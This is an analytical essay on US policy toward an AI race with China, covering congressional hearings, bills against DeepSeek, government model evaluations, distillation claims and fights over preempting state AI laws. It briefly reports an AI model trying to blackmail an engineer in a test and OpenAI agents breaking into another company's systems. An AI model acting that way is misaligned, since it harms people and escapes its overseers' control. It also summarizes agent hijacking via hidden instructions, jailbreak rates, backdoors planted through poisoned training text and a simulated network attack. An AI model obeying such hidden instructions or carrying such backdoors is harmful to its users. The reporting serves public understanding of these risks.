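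The United States began the first Manhattan Project largely out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. The Americans had good reason to act on what they knew at the time, but Germany gave up a full-scale effort in 1942. The Americans did not establish this until late 1944, so they spent more than two years racing a competitor who had dropped out. By then the project had enough momentum to continue without the German threat.

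Some arguments for developing AGI quickly do not depend on China racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a large American lead would leave time to make AI safe, since the leader could slow down at the dangerous moment without being overtaken. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development of AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, respond to Aschenbrenner that a leader may not use its lead for safety, and that a rival who expects to be dominated might attack before that happens. If China is not racing, the United States already has some of the time Aschenbrenner wanted to gain, and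 could use it for safety now.

### How the story could make itself true

A race can start even if neither side wants one. Suppose each government would most like both to hold back, an outcome it scores as 4. Racing alone scores 3, both racing scores 2, and holding back while the other races scores 0. If a government thinks the other is racing with probability *p*, its expected score is 3 − *p* from racing and 4 − 4*p* from holding back, so racing is better once *p* is more than one-third. A race can therefore start if each government finds it fairly likely that the other is already racing, and a public call for a Manhattan Project would help convince Beijing that the US is.

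The result changes if a government thinks that AGI would let the winner dominate the world. Being the only one to race then scores highest, and the government will race whatever the other does. American talk of a race would then matter for a different reason, because it might persuade Chinese leaders that AGI is possible and worth having, though a huge American program would be more persuasive than any speech.

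As early as 2018, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh) treated the story of a race as a risk in itself, separate from the risks of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety. In October 2026, Rendall and his coauthors judged that China did not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence but might feel compelled to if the story of a race became widely accepted.

Some early steps toward a race are visible. The commission's 2024 report acknowledged that American export controls had helped push China to develop its own chips faster. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which each American restriction leads China to seek new ways to pressure the United States. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration released its plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance.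 A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

That last account is a single anecdote, and the other evidence is partial. China wanted to stop depending on foreign technology long before Americans talked about AGI, and it would probably have built up its chip industry anyway, though more slowly. Nobody has shown that American rhetoric has changed Beijing's goals for AI.

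### The hearing of June 2025

On June 25, 2025, the House Select Committee on China held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee's announcement, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), advertised it as a hearing on the "AI arms race". Eight Republicans and eight Democrats attended, according to the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

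Members of both parties started from the premise that China is a threat. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, said China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI", according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation".

They then turned to particular policies, some of which the hearing's title did not suggest. Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from the film *The Matrix* to illustrate AI escaping human control. He said he was writing an AGI Safety Act that would require such systems to follow human values and obey the laws that apply to people. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that he wanted this for both American and Chinese AI, and that he said it was common sense that neither "should be released until we know it's safe".

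Other members raised similar worries. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked about superintelligence as a threat to human existence. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, tried to blackmail an engineer. This is evidence against the charge that concern about China crowds out concern about safety, since a hearing about beating China gave members an occasion to discuss whether American AI was safe.

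The witnesses used the threat to argue for different proposals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) that the United States could win the race but also had to get safety right, and he asked for a federal framework. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, wanted modest rules soon, so that an accident would not lead to the kind of overreaction that he thought had crippled nuclear power. Nimitz Tech's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) recorded repeated calls for more electricity and computing capacity.

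Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether safety would make the United States lose the race. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defense think tank, replied that he worried more about going too slowly. "My suspicion is there's no parallel conversation going on in the PRC," he said, meaning a Chinese debate about the risks.

Published evidence already contradicted him. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) had collected statements by Chinese scientists and officials about those risks. Researchers at Peking University had written that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. A Chinese standards body had told companies to be careful with models able to deceive people or copy themselves. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for such statements, so their collection shows that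 the Chinese debate exists but not how much it influences the government.

Mahnken had called the scope of the competition "uncertain" in his *Testimony before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), which gave the committee an opening to ask what China was trying to build. In the exchanges that Fox Business and Transformer reported, nobody asked Krishnamoorthi or the witnesses how they knew that China was making an all-out push for AGI. The committee had not called a specialist in Chinese AI policy who could have answered.

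Congress has not created the Manhattan Project that the commission proposed. In the defense act it passed that December, it instead told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI and adversaries' work in the field.

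## What Congress feared from DeepSeek, and what tests found

In January 2025 Congress faced a Chinese AI product that anyone could test, whereas the claim that China was racing to AGI concerned a system nobody had built. DeepSeek, owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. It rivaled OpenAI's models and seemed to have cost far less to develop. Fortune reported that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's store (Confino, 2025). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI companies use, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and the first bill followed that week.

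### The bills

The most far-reaching bill, from Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, would have banned trade in AI technology with China in both directions, along with joint research and American investment. Violators could have faced up to 20 years in prison, and critics pointed out that the wording might cover a person who downloaded DeepSeek.

On February 6, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, proposed a narrower bill to keep the app off federal employees' official devices. Brown's *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices* (2025) noted that the government already had a similar rule for TikTok. Nextgov's *Lawmakers move to ban DeepSeek’s AI from government devices* (2025) reported 16 more sponsors from both parties. In June, a third bill proposed a government-wide list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that agencies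 could not use, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025).

| Measure | Lead sponsors | Reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act | Hawley (R) | Everyone in the United States | Not enacted |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Gottheimer (D), LaHood (R) | Federal employees' devices | Not enacted as a separate law |
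| No Adversarial AI Act | Senators Rick Scott (R) and Gary Peters (D), with members of the House Select Committee on China | All federal agencies | Not enacted as a separate law |
| Defense act for fiscal year 2026, sections 1532 and 6604 | Part of the annual defense bill | Defense Department, its contractors and intelligence agencies | Law since December 2025 |

The defense act is narrower than some descriptions of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes section 1532 as a ban on AI systems from China and the other three countries. The text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, and it bars contractors from using that AI in their defense work. It only required the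 defense secretary to "consider" a ban on AI from every other Chinese company. The secretary can also grant waivers for research, testing and certain missions.

The Department of Homeland Security did not order civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their computer systems until October 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). That was 20 months after Gottheimer and LaHood introduced their bill, even though almost nobody had defended the government's use of DeepSeek. The parties easily agreed to ban government use, which cost American businesses little, but no ban on private use has become law.

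### The Select Committee's four claims

On April 16, 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, published the committee's report *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025). They called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" and made four claims, about data, censorship, copying and chips. They stated the first two as facts, but called copying "highly likely" and wrote that DeepSeek's model "appears to be powered" by restricted hardware. The committee majority's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), dropped the caution about copying.

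The committee wrote that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through systems connected to a company on the US government's list of Chinese military companies. The evidence that the data goes to China is strong, because DeepSeek discloses this in its own privacy policy, as The Tribune's *US lawmakers unveil Bipartisan 'No Adversarial AI Act'* noted. CyberScoop reported that the data includes chat histories, device details and the rhythm of a user's typing.

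The evidence for the military connection is weaker. The security firm Feroot found code in DeepSeek's web login page that could send information to the company in question, the state-owned telecom firm China Mobile. Neither Feroot nor the researchers who checked its work for the Associated Press saw this happen in tests from North America, though they couldn't rule it out for some users. Chinese law could oblige DeepSeek to hand over Americans' chats, but no public evidence shows that it has done so.

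The committee's evidence of censorship included a test by the magazine Wired, described by Taiwan News. When asked about Taiwan's political status or its president, or just to say something about Taiwan, DeepSeek's chatbot declined and offered to talk about math, coding and logic. The committee also compared DeepSeek's answers with those of ChatGPT and Claude. The law firm Mintz (2025) quotes the committee's estimate that DeepSeek altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive subjects 85 percent of the time. Later government tests confirmed the censorship, but they measured something narrower and found much lower rates.

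**Copying.** OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. DeepSeek's earlier model V3, the base for R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. That is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because DeepSeek trained on the public web, which contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT. DeepSeek's researchers later told reviewers for *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's records could settle the question, but they are not public.

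*Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025) put DeepSeek's stock of Nvidia chips at more than 60,000 and said the company may have obtained them by getting around export controls. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had estimated a similar total, but about half of it was the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China and could sell there without a license until the month of the release. The estimate also included about 10,000 H100s, a stronger chip that American rules had kept out of China since 2022. If DeepSeek had those in China, someone probably broke the rules. The committee wrote that DeepSeek used chips "currently restricted", which is true of the H20s but does not mean that buying them was illegal at the time.

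### The app and the downloaded model

The claim about data is true of DeepSeek's app and website but not of every use of its models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone can download them.

If the manager of a medical clinic pastes patients' notes into DeepSeek's phone app for a summary, the notes go to DeepSeek, which stores them in China. If the clinic instead downloads the model's weights and runs it on its own computer, the notes stay on that computer, which can be offline. If the clinic rents the model from an American cloud company, the notes go to that company.

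Running a Chinese model can therefore be more private than using an American chatbot. In his April 2026 testimony, Lohn said that even major American companies used Chinese models because they could keep sensitive data on their own servers instead of sending it to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Other problems remain when a company downloads the model. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that DeepSeek's models stayed censored when testers ran them locally. Lohn also cited the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek's model wrote code with more security flaws when told it was working for Tibetans or Uyghurs. The flaws may be a side effect of political training, and the finding does not show that anyone planned them.

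A downloaded model could also contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, describes one in R1. A Western researcher had put it there by planting text in public code that he guessed AI companies would train on. Mahmood argued that if one person could do this to a Chinese model, Chinese intelligence could do it to American ones.

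Gottheimer and LaHood aimed their bill at the app. The defense act covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, so it also stops the Pentagon from running the downloaded weights.

### What government testers measured

On September 30, 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update and V3.1) and four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI tested them on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks.

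The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in programming and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), GPT-5-mini did about as well as DeepSeek's best model and cost 35 percent less. This undercut the idea that DeepSeek was the cheaper option.

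CAISI's security tests covered two kinds of attack. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to turn it against its user. Agents running on R1's update, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow the hidden instructions. In a simulated office, they sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and passed on login details. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get around the model's refusals. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1's update complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

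CAISI also counted how often the models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives. Ticong reports that DeepSeek did so in 5 percent of its answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. CAISI summarized the difference as DeepSeek repeating four times as many of these narratives. These rates are far below the committee's 85 percent partly because CAISI counted specific false narratives, while the committee also counted suppressed answers.

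President Trump had directed CAISI to test Chinese models in his AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The results are still useful because CAISI described its comparisons and published findings that did not favor American companies. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January. None of the main findings concerned data going to China.

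### Later tests

CAISI has since tested several newer Chinese models, and some of its earlier findings no longer hold for them. In December, CAISI (2025) reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. On a larger set of questions than before, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. An American using it in English would see much less of the censorship than a Chinese user would.

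In May 2026 CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of two months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public, so companies could not have trained on the answers to those.

CAISI estimated the gap with a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ, and assumes that

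p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))),

where p is the chance that the model solves the task. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5's odds would be about 14 to 1, or a 93 percent chance.

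Unlike its predecessors, V4 Pro was also a bargain. It cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

Security had improved too, which showed that DeepSeek's weak defenses in 2025 were not inherent to Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that no publicly known hijacking attack worked on that model, made by the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Attacks designed for the model sometimes worked, and it resisted them less well than closed American models did. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused when CAISI had it build attacks on real software flaws. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did.

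*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported joint British and American government tests of a later Moonshot model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result overstates what the model could do against a well-protected company.

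### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American AI companies object when a rival does it with their models, since their terms of service forbid it.

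Mahmood writes that a rival can do this to a company that blocks Chinese customers by opening accounts under false identities, sending questions in bulk and training on the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI told the Select Committee in a memo that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to do this. OpenAI said the companies also used its models to filter training data and to score a model's answers in place of human raters. Google published its own account of such attacks the same day and Anthropic did so on February 23, but neither addressed its account to Congress.

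Anthropic gave the most specific figures. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to the Chinese company MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the one company that Congress had banned by name.

The public has the companies' counts and descriptions of the attacks but not the account records behind them. The companies would also benefit if Congress restricted cheaper rivals, and OpenAI had already called DeepSeek state-controlled in its 2025 comments on the White House's AI plan. Still, three competitors have described similar attacks, which is reasonable evidence that they happened.

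How much distillation helped is much less certain. Mahmood argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones so consistently that copying must be the main reason. A steady lag could have other causes, such as shared access to published research or a lasting shortage of chips. Mahmood also concedes that distillation's effect is hard to estimate. The committees' November 2026 report nevertheless concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

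The committee's word "unlawful" is also open to dispute. Lohn told the U.S.-China commission that it was uncertain whether distillation broke federal laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage. He thought the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which senators introduced in April 2026, might help make distillation explicitly illegal. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI and other American companies are themselves being sued for training on other people's work without permission.

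### How close Chinese models are

The committee's *DeepSeek Unmasked* opens with an unnamed American executive's estimate that the American lead was about three months, not the 18 that some in the industry claimed. Epoch AI, a research group, later calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Government testers' estimates in 2026 were all longer than the executive's.

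| Estimate | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Best downloadable models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking | About 5 months |

CAISI's figures combine several abilities, including programming and mathematics, while UK AISI's cover only hacking. CAISI's figures also predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October.

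On hacking, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, which implies a lag of about five months. In July, UK AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. A Chinese model from October that scores between American models from March and July could be counted as either seven months behind or three. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit trend lines to both countries' models and measure the distance between them, which avoids that choice but can hide a sudden jump. American companies also have stronger models that they do not sell to the public, so the gap in what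 the two countries can build may be larger.

American companies care less about the gap than about the price and quality of the models they can download. According to Lohn, American developers once had the most capable downloadable models, but Chinese developers have overtaken them.

### From federal phones to American companies

By mid-2026 officials had turned their attention from federal employees' phones to American businesses that run Chinese models. Cooper (2026), in *CNBC*, relayed a report in July that the government wanted to restrict this use. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American downloadable models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that the Treasury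 and the White House had discussed a rule covering companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee published a joint report on Chinese models. The committees are more specific in it than the Select Committee was in 2025. They accept that American companies choose these models for cost, flexibility and performance, and that the United States lacks a competitive alternative. Their first set of recommendations is about building one.

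They also compare Chinese AI to equipment from Huawei, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid to remove. The comparison is fair on dependence but weaker on spying, because Huawei's equipment carried other people's calls and data and needed updates from its maker, while a downloaded model can run offline.

The committees warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. The concern is reasonable because backdoors are hard to find, but a test that finds nothing can't disprove it. The committees put some of their material in a classified annex.

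### Risks that American models share

Most of the risks that testers found in DeepSeek's models also exist in American ones, often to a smaller degree. Some jailbreaks also worked on American models. Mahmood cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model of any size, regardless of the developer's nationality. CAISI noted that users can remove the safeguards from any model they run themselves, which is also true of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

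American models are the greater danger where ability matters most. The best American models were better at hacking than every Chinese model CAISI tested, and Lohn described a Chinese attacker who used Anthropic's models against real victims. American chatbots also store people's conversations, and the US has no general federal privacy law, though an American court can order an American company to stop misusing those conversations.

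The DeepSeek bills did not address any of this because they restricted AI by country of origin. The defense act that banned DeepSeek also included two provisions for the military that cover American products. Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to protect all its AI systems against jailbreaks and planted training data, and section 1533 sets up a team to assess the models it buys. Congress passed no equivalent rules for the hospitals, banks and phone users who face the same weaknesses.

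House members did respond to a failure of American AI in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. They unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

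## The attempt to block state AI laws

Congress cited the danger from China to justify restricting DeepSeek. From March 2025, AI companies and leading Republicans also cited it to argue against state restrictions on American AI. They wanted preemption, a federal law that overrides state law on the same subject. States were passing most of the country's AI rules because Congress had passed so few. The president, the House Speaker and several of the largest AI companies supported the campaign, but it had not produced a law by December 2026.

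### What OpenAI asked for

On March 13, 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for President Trump's AI Action Plan. In them, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, listed American state laws among China's advantages in AI. He argued that these laws were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so every new rule helped China. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year.

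OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership in which companies would share information with the federal government and let it test their models. In return, they would be exempt from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. Lehane gave the example of SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

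Lehane made a stronger claim about copyright, writing that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use copyrighted text freely and American ones could not. OpenAI and its rivals had trained their models on vast amounts of such text, and authors and newspapers were suing them.

Later events have not supported the copyright warning. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on training with books, though on limited grounds, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate sites. Anthropic has continued to develop some of the most capable models in the world despite the payment.

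The count of 781 bills is also a poor measure of the burden on companies, because most state bills, like most bills in Congress, never become law. By that summer the states had adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, and many of those dealt with narrow subjects such as fake sexual images or the government's own use of AI.

### Cruz and the lesson of the internet

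Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the argument at a May 8, 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In his opening statement, transcribed in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Video Sen. Ted Cruz presiding over hearing with Sam Altman* (2025), he said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and that the country had to choose between its entrepreneurial tradition and Europe's "command and control policies".

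His model was the 1990s, when Congress regulated the internet lightly and, he said, passed a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes. The 1998 moratorium originally lasted three years, though Congress kept renewing it and made it permanent in 2016. It covered only certain taxes, and states could still apply their consumer protection laws to websites, so it is a poor precedent for suspending most state rules on a technology.

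Cruz's evidence about Europe was weak too. He said the American economy had grown from about the same size as Europe's to 50 percent larger, and that technology and the shale oil and gas boom explained nearly all of the difference. Shale has nothing to do with AI rules, and the European Union's AI Act dates only from 2024. Europe's capital market is also more divided.

The witnesses agreed with Cruz about state laws. According to Tiber Creek Group's summary of the hearing, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a patchwork of state rules would slow innovation. He and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, both favored a single federal approach. Altman was calmer about China than Lehane, who had written in OpenAI's submission that DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrowing. Altman told Cruz that DeepSeek's model was "not a huge deal". In an interview after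 the hearing, Cruz said losing to China would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

### Ten years without state rules

Within days, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a moratorium into Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with exceptions such as laws that apply to all products alike. OpenAI's proposal had been much narrower, covering only rules about the security of advanced models and only companies that joined the federal partnership. The committee offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

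The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The vote is poor evidence of majority support for the moratorium, since the bill also covered taxes, Medicaid and immigration enforcement. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted yes and later said she had not known the moratorium was in the bill.

Republicans had chosen a budget bill to avoid the filibuster, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for federal money to fit the Senate's rules for such bills. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's fact sheet, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, states could share $500 million for AI infrastructure if they stopped enforcing their AI rules for ten years, and a state that refused the money could keep its rules. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also put the states' existing broadband grants at risk.

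Cruz presented the vote as a test of loyalty against China, saying that removing the moratorium would be "a massive gift to communist China", according to a Daily Caller report republished by The Daily BS (2025). He also argued to Republicans that Democratic states would force "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) on AI companies, and predicted that few Republicans would want to defy Trump.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the Republican opposition, first proposed a two-year pause. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on five years, with exceptions for child safety and for laws protecting artists from imitation. She abandoned the deal the next day, saying it would still let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Blackburn and Cantwell to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina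 opposed.

The vote count exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to strike because he had already lost, and other supporters of preemption had no reason to cast an unpopular vote for a provision that was going to fail. He lost because a small number of Republicans would not change their position and the Democratic caucus was united against him.

### From the defense bill to the president

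In July Trump's AI Action Plan directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some grants. In September Cruz published a framework for AI law that could have overridden state rules, along with a draft bill to let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Cruz said the objective was "to win the race for AI," MeriTalk reported.

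House Republican leaders then tried to put the block in the annual defense bill. On November 18 Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*) and that without one China would easily catch up. The next day, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new wording. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties objected, as did Republican governors. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defense bill was not the best place for the measure.

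That same bill included the limits on investment in Chinese technology and the ban on DeepSeek at the Pentagon. Its managers left out the measure to block state AI laws, although that measure's supporters also cited China.

Trump acted alone on December 11, signing an executive order in which he said AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win the race. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain leftover broadband money. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

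On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for the law it wanted. According to Biometric Update, the administration argued that states should not regulate AI development because it was "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and security. It also argued that states should not punish developers when other people used their models to break the law. But it accepted that states could keep enforcing general child-protection laws, including against AI-generated sexual images of children. Nine months earlier, Cruz had made a similar argument in resisting Blackburn, insisting that such laws were already safe.

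In July, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a draft statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict.

### Colorado gives way

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the broadest state AI law and the one the administration most often cited as a bad example. It required companies that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing to guard against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with misgivings. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who supports preemption, told a House committee that Polis had since asked Congress to override the law and had endorsed a federal moratorium. Colorado delayed the law in 2025 after businesses and local governments complained about the cost of compliance.

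Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then sued over Colorado's law. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a much lighter replacement based on notifying people. EPIC said the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Polis had wanted to weaken the law well before the executive order, and his reasons had more to do with local businesses than with China.

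### An offer of federal rules

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner on preemption before finding Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. On June 4, 2026, they released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the earlier attempts, it offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft under which states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours. Auditors licensed by CAISI would check their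 compliance twice a year. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called this the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed but thought Congress should reject the draft as written. Bullock saw two large gains in the framework. Federal agencies could write detailed rules and set minimum standards for auditors, which no state had the staff to do. They would also build expertise before they urgently needed it.

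Bullock objected to the word "specifically". The sponsors may have meant to replace only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which impose similar duties. But courts often look at what a law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule about chatbots and children might be overridden if a company could obey it only by changing how it trained the model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

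Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn federal rules from a minimum that states could exceed into a maximum. NetChoice, which lobbies for technology companies, supported the effort but disliked the audits.

| Attempt | State laws affected | Offered in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI, for 10 years | Nothing | Passed the House inside the larger bill |
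| Senate version, June 2025 | The same, in states that took the money | Shares of $500 million | Struck out, 99–1 |
| Defense bill, autumn 2025 | Wording never settled | Wording never settled | Left out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws the administration considers onerous | Nothing | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for 3 years | Federal audits, reporting and safety plans | Draft only |

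One of the draft's Republican supporters, Erin Houchin of Indiana, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan gave a different reason for her support, writing that Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed Washington that April, had persuaded her to act. Alarm about an American model thus helped Obernolte gain a Democratic partner after a year of argument about China had failed to do so.

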